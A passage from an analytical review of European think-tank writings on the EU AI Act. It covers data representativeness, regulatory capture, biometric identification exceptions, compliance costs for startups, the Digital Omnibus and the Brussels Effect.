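Farisco concludes that European regulation concentrates on privacy and transparency and needs a broader ethical analysis. He worries that people will credit ChatGPT with judgement it lacks and leave moral choices to it, and that those who know how to use it will gain an advantage over others. He recommends more public consultation, careful language from researchers, and flexible rules alongside the Act's risk categories. His description of regulation fits the Italian case, though a data protection authority naturally concentrates on data protection. It fits the Act less well, because the Act's category of systemic risk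 includes threats to safety and to society as a whole. He also proposes no specific legal duty to stop people from trusting a chatbot too much.

In his chapter in the 2023 volume, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino proposes that public authorities keep control of the state's education data and use it to build a foundation model for education. Companies would pay for or receive access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software use the model without seeing the data. Two Spanish researchers had instead urged the state to share the data itself with researchers and companies.

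His main reason is that pupils cannot avoid giving schools their data. Test results and family circumstances also reveal much more about a person than maps or weather records, which governments can publish with little danger. A model trained on local material would suit the national curriculum better than one trained mostly on the internet, where English dominates. Small firms that could not process the data themselves could build tutoring programs on the model. The authority could refuse access for purposes it considered harmful.

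Like the AI Now brief, this proposal rests on the idea that choices made in training affect every product built on a model. But it protects privacy less than it might seem to. Bello y Villarino suggests that the authorities may not need to remove personal details before training, because they could filter them out of the model's output instead. The filter would have to recognise details about any pupil, in any wording. The authorities would also need a legal basis for the training itself, which the Italian authority accused OpenAI of lacking.

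Cost is another problem. Bello y Villarino thinks each country needs its own model, and Belgium might need several because its regions differ in language and curriculum. He expects private companies to help build the models but gives no budget. The plan would also give governments considerable influence over what tutoring software teaches. He wants teachers, parents and students to help design it, which would reduce this danger if they had real power to reject the result.

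### Requirements that may be impossible to meet

In her chapter on the unintended consequences of regulation, Liza argues that lawmakers must get the timing, scope and method of a law right. She writes that rules should arrive neither too early nor too late and should allow time to adjust, and that companies must be able to comply with them in practice.

She blames India's former system of business licences for decades of slow growth. But she also cites the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people because of errors in its Horizon computer system, to argue for strict oversight of technology. Neither example shows whether the AI Act is too strict. The EU's decision in 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements because standards were late is better evidence for her concern about timing.

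Liza also warns that companies might move to countries with lighter rules, comply only on paper or disclose less. Moving would not help a company that still wanted European customers, since the Act, as she notes, applies to foreign products sold in the EU. The other two dangers are more plausible, because an authority has to look closely to tell whether a company's practice is as good as its documentation.

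She considered some requirements technically infeasible and doubted that language models could reason well enough to explain their decisions. Her view of their reasoning is now out of date, but a model that reasons well can still give an explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Her question about what kind of explanation a law should require is therefore still useful.

Liza's most precise argument concerns Article 10, which covers the data used for high-risk systems. The 2021 draft required data to be representative, free of errors and complete. The final text requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. She argues that meeting even this requirement amounts to solving a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable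 time. A company that claims to comply would have to show that it had solved such a problem.

The set cover problem asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list. Imagine a company that develops recruitment software and wants its data to include five groups of applicants. It has four datasets:

| Dataset | Groups it contains |
|---|---|
| A | Young, middle-aged |
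| B | Older, disabled |
| C | Middle-aged, older, non-native speakers |
| D | Non-native speakers |

The smallest solution combines datasets A and B with either C or D. With thousands of groups and datasets, finding the smallest solution could take too long to be practical. But Article 10 does not require the smallest collection, so the company can use all four datasets and check that every group appears, which is easy even for a long list. It can also use simple arithmetic to compare each group's share of the data with its share of the applicants.

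Liza does not prove that the legal requirement is equivalent to set cover, and she accepts that approximate methods and a legal standard of reasonableness can make such problems manageable. The word "sufficiently" allows both. The harder questions are which groups matter and how much data about each is enough. A recruiter that builds on someone else's foundation model may also know little about the data used to train it. The Act requires the model's provider to publish only a summary of the training content, which may not show whether older or disabled applicants are well represented.

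## Supervision, surveillance and the burden on companies after adoption

Two chapters of ELF's 2024 volume deal with the risk that public authorities will be too weak to supervise AI, or too eager to use it. The 2025 study focuses more on companies and argues that the Act confuses them and slows them down.

### How companies capture a weak authority

In his chapter of the volume by Aristovnik and colleagues, Fabio Ashtar Telarico uses Bulgaria as a case study to argue that poorer member states cannot supervise large technology companies well. The Act's rules are the same everywhere, but each state pays for its own market surveillance authority, which needs experts in AI, data protection and cybersecurity. A state that cannot afford a new agency will probably give the work to an existing one, even if that agency is already overworked. Several bodies coordinate these authorities, and the Commission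 can overrule a national decision after an objection.

In 1971, the economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it supervises. In Telarico's account, a crisis or a new technology first prompts politicians to create an authority with vague powers and a small budget. The public soon loses interest, but lobbyists keep dealing with the authority at every level, down to its inspectors. Officials who push for strict enforcement make powerful enemies and stop advancing, so promotions go to those who avoid conflict. Politicians usually appoint the head, and they may depend on corporate money or fear that a large employer will leave.

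Telarico's main evidence comes from the tobacco industry. He cites research that found the industry had influence in Bulgaria's economy and finance ministries and its customs agency. The media regulator ignored favourable coverage of tobacco products, and this coverage correlated with sponsorship agreements. He also cites a press report of a recording in which leaders of the party We Continue the Change called the heads of independent bodies "our people". The party had recently joined Renew Europe.

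This is good evidence that Bulgarian authorities are vulnerable, but Telarico does not compare them with authorities in richer countries. His description of officials' careers even comes from a former employee of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Wealthy states were also slow to prepare for the Act. In the interview study *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a recruitment-technology company said that Germany still had no authority in place to supervise AI in autumn 2025.

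Telarico wants an EU fund to train national regulators, directed where the need is greatest, and US-style rewards for whistle-blowers. Under these proposals, the AI Office would become independent of the Commission, as the European Medicines Agency gradually did. It would rule on objections to national decisions, and companies could appeal to the Court of Justice. National authorities could order immediate measures throughout their country and publicly name offenders, including police forces.

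He would also abolish the AI Board, which he describes as a body of industry representatives, although its members represent the member states. Without the Board, small states would lose a place where they have the same voice as large ones.

The fund and the independent office both address the causes of capture that Telarico describes. Stronger national powers do not, because a captured authority could use them to protect favoured companies. He also wants national authorities to play a central role in public investment in AI, with priority for European systems, so they would promote some of the companies they supervise. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, but the Office is still part of the Commission, not independent.

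Telarico asks for stronger public authorities, while Prem and most contributors to the 2025 study ask for lighter rules. The two demands are partly compatible. Several companies told Hacker and colleagues that they had nobody to ask for guidance, and a well-staffed authority could answer their questions.

### Biometric identification

Šárka Shoup's chapter in the same volume, "We Do Not Want Big Brother in the EU", reports a dispute among Czech members of the European Parliament. Marcel Kolaja of the Pirate Party said the rules should have banned facial recognition cameras but had "explicitly legalised" them. Michaela Šojdrová replied that such systems could help find missing children, of whom the EU registers more than 250,000 a year. Shoup is mostly reassured, and writes that nobody will track ordinary citizens in real time as they walk down the street.

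The Act treats similar techniques very differently depending on their use:

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Police identify people in public places in real time | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Police search recorded footage for a person's face | High-risk, lawful under conditions |
| A border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport | Generally allowed, as verification |
| An employer or school infers people's emotions from their faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

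The exceptions in Article 5 allow the police to use real-time identification for three purposes: to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against an imminent threat to life or a threat of terrorism; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law that permits such use, and the police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must apply for it within 24 hours.

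Kolaja's objection is therefore overstated for live cameras, since a country can refuse to allow them at all. It is stronger for recorded footage, because the police may wait up to 48 hours before requesting approval for a search and need no approval to first identify a suspect from objective evidence. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. But these safeguards are among the high-risk requirements that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027.

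Shoup's reassurance leaves out how the exceptions work in practice. To find one suspect, a camera system has to compare every passing face with the suspect's, so the search affects everyone who walks by. At a station with 100,000 visitors a day, a system that wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most one correct one.

Telarico points to another gap. When there is an imminent threat to public safety, the police can use a high-risk system that has not passed its assessment and seek authorisation afterwards. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. This protects people only if the authority has the expertise and independence to refuse.

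### Bovenzi's case that the Act is unclear

In her foreword to the 2025 study by Cappelletti and colleagues, Svenja Hahn complains that fear and regulation have dominated Europe's debates on AI. She calls for less red tape and easier access to capital, but does not say which provisions of the AI Act she would now remove. In 2023 she had praised Parliament's version of the Act for its liberal character.

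Gian Marco Bovenzi, a data-risk specialist at the consultancy Deloitte, begins with the Act's vocabulary, counting 68 definitions, 517 uses of "provider" and 228 of "obligation". These counts reflect the law's length, but a law can be easier to apply when it defines its terms.

Bovenzi also objects that a company may not know whether it is a provider, deployer, importer, distributor or authorised representative, and sometimes it is more than one of these. Suppose a company licenses an AI tool and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the company's own data. He asks whether the company still only uses the tool or has developed a new system, for which it would have far heavier duties.

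Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A shop that fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries does none of these things. If it turns the same chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it meets the third condition. Bovenzi writes that Article 25 appears to leave out general-purpose systems, but his summary of the third condition includes them.

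Bovenzi is more convincing about the Commission's online compliance checker, which he says also treats companies as providers when no high-risk system is involved. If he is right, a company that relies on the checker may take on duties that the law does not impose. What counts as a "substantial" modification is also a matter of judgement.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations, the limit is 10^24, far more than a small firm is likely to use. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that a company above the limit still takes on duties that only the original developer can fulfil, such as those on copyright.

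Bovenzi also notes that the Act itself does not sort AI into the four risk tiers found in most guides. "Minimal risk" is indeed the guides' label, but his own three categories (prohibited systems, high-risk systems and general-purpose models) leave out the transparency duties for chatbots and generated content.

His last example is the threshold in Article 51 for the most capable general-purpose models, set at 10^25 floating-point operations. Engineers must calculate a model's training compute, and lawyers must decide whether to challenge the classification, but few companies have to do this work. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) estimate in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* that about ten companies worldwide build such models.

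Bovenzi considers prohibited and high-risk systems relatively easy to recognise, but many of the companies in the interview study said high-risk systems were hard to recognise. Recognising high-risk systems matters more than recognising prohibited ones because many more companies may build them. Bovenzi also praises the GDPR as clearer and less burdensome than the AI Act, whereas Jakulin had called the GDPR exceedingly costly in ELF's 2019 paper. By 2025 companies had seven years' experience of applying the GDPR, while the AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply.

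### What compliance costs

Hahn, Bovenzi and Shoup warn about the burden on companies, but none estimates what compliance costs. Bovenzi writes only of an "enormous amount of time (and money)". Shoup mentions Tesla's reluctance to offer autonomous driving in Europe and the EU's resistance to genetically modified crops, but laws other than the AI Act govern both.

Shoup gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. A startup with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for breaching a high-risk requirement.

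When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. A company without a quality management system would also have to create one, which a supporting study for the Commission put at €193,000 to €330,000. This extra cost would probably fall on a startup with five employees but not on a large manufacturer, which probably has such a system already.

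Hacker and colleagues provide more recent evidence of a different kind. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned their study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The team conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose companies of different sizes, in sectors from banking to car-making, as well as civil society organisations. Two researchers grouped recurring statements into themes without a fixed list of categories. A sample like this can show what problems companies have, but not how common they are or what they cost on average.

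The companies generally welcomed the Act's aims and its risk-based approach. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones, and Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, saw broad agreement on banning some surveillance and profiling systems. The companies' criticism was mostly about how to apply the law. They found it hard to tell which systems were high-risk, who was responsible after fine-tuning, and how to comply before technical standards and authorities were ready.

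Companies also complained of doing the same work twice. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90 per cent with German banking rules. However, the Act lets banks meet most of its quality-management duty by following EU financial law, so N26 may avoid some of the duplication. Medical software companies feared that the same product would need two separate assessments.

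Small firms have fewer people to do this work. The head of Zana Technologies, a health-technology company, said a startup in a high-risk field had to hire a regulatory officer as well as a technical director "from day one". Some companies avoided high-risk products altogether. The high-risk requirements did not yet apply, so the companies were describing preparation costs and expectations. The head of research at Empion, the recruitment-technology company, said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that documentation was part of good engineering. In the same study, she also called the Act potentially one of the greatest obstacles to innovation in European regulation.

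Civil society groups feared that simplification would weaken people's rights. A representative of one group, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, found it somewhat hypocritical that economic actors contributed to delays and then used them as a reason to reopen the law.

Uuk and Tamkivi argue that ordinary bureaucracy harms startups more than AI safeguards do. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and Tamkivi is a venture capitalist. They write that founding a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and costs about €200, while in Belgium notary fees alone exceed €1,000 and the process can take weeks. They make a good case that the strictest duties on models hardly affect startups, but they do not discuss the high-risk requirements, which can apply to a company with five employees.

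The claim that the Act burdens startups is therefore plausible for those that build high-risk systems, especially if they must also comply with another safety law. The evidence is much weaker for startups in general. The interviews took place before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which later met some of the companies' complaints:

| Complaint | Response in the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Deadlines came before standards and authorities were ready | Postponed the high-risk requirements |
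| Small firms faced too much paperwork | Extended simplified documentation and quality management to more firms |
| The Act overlapped with other safety laws | Moved most rules on AI in machinery to the machinery law |
| Too many authorities shared supervision | Gave the AI Office sole responsibility for more systems |

None of these changes settles who is responsible for a fine-tuned model or makes it easier to tell whether a system is high-risk.

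### The Brussels Effect

The "Brussels Effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford in 2012, is the spread of EU rules to other parts of the world. Global companies often follow EU rules everywhere because they want access to the European market, and other governments copy the laws. The GDPR is the usual example. In three chapters of their study, Cappelletti and colleagues examine whether EU rules on AI can spread in the same way.

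Antonios Nestoras, who runs the think tank European Policy Innovation Council, doubts that rules are enough. Whoever builds an AI system chooses its data, languages and safeguards, and a regulator who depends on foreign suppliers has little influence over those choices. He wants Europe to export working systems as well as rules, which he calls the "Brussels Innovation Effect". For example, a foreign hospital that bought a European diagnostic system because it worked well would also get the privacy protections in its design.

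Nestoras proposes shared computing centres, democratically governed datasets, audited open models and places to test systems against EU rules. Europe would concentrate on health, sustainable industry, multilingual public services and infrastructure such as power grids. He does not say what this would cost, and a foreign buyer could remove the European safeguards from an open model.

His figures are unreliable. He writes that in 2024 Europe had less than 7 per cent of private AI investment and less than 5 per cent of the most advanced computing capacity, but the footnote cites a discussion paper from 2021, which cannot contain data for 2024. He also writes that American computing clusters exceed 10^25 operations and that Europe's largest public facilities are ten times smaller. Like Farisco, he treats a total number of operations as a speed. A cluster a tenth as fast as the 10,000 chips in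 the earlier example could still perform 10^25 operations, but it would need about 290 days instead of 29.

Nestoras also says AI cut false positives in Swedish breast cancer screening by 44 per cent. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and hardly changed the rate of false positives. None of this refutes his argument that Europe should build more, but his figures do not show how far behind Europe is.

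Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University and former Hong Kong legislator, thinks the Brussels Effect is weaker for AI than it was for online services. The effect relies on the attraction of a large market, but the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own AI models. Mok wants the EU to keep its emphasis on rights and take a larger part in setting global standards. He also wants it to defend the involvement of researchers, companies and civil society in internet governance, which he fears authoritarian governments will replace with state control.

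Claudia del Pozo, director of the Eon Institute, a Mexican think tank, finds that Latin American lawmakers have borrowed heavily from the Act. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar system of risk levels in December 2024, and Colombia's Congress had received more than 20 AI bills by May 2025. But many governments in the region lack the agencies to enforce such laws. Lawmakers may require audits for bias without specifying who should carry them out. Del Pozo concludes that the EU's influence is often more symbolic than real.

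Del Pozo also describes pressure from the United States. In March 2024 two Brazilian senators met officials and technology executives in Washington, and they later introduced 32 amendments that weakened the bill. She links this to the Trump administration's deregulation policy. But the Senate voted before Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the episode is better evidence of the influence of American companies.

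In their conclusion, the study's editors adopt much of Nestoras's programme. They call for investment in computing and data, an AI ombudsman to handle complaints, and a safety agency to set technical standards. Both bodies would need the expertise and independence that Telarico finds lacking in national authorities. The editors want compliance to be rigorous without overburdening companies, and consider predictable rules and proportionate enforcement as important as simplification. But they also want AI systems to be tested for resistance to attacks and their environmental impact to be measured, which could add to companies' work. They name no article of the Act that lawmakers should repeal.
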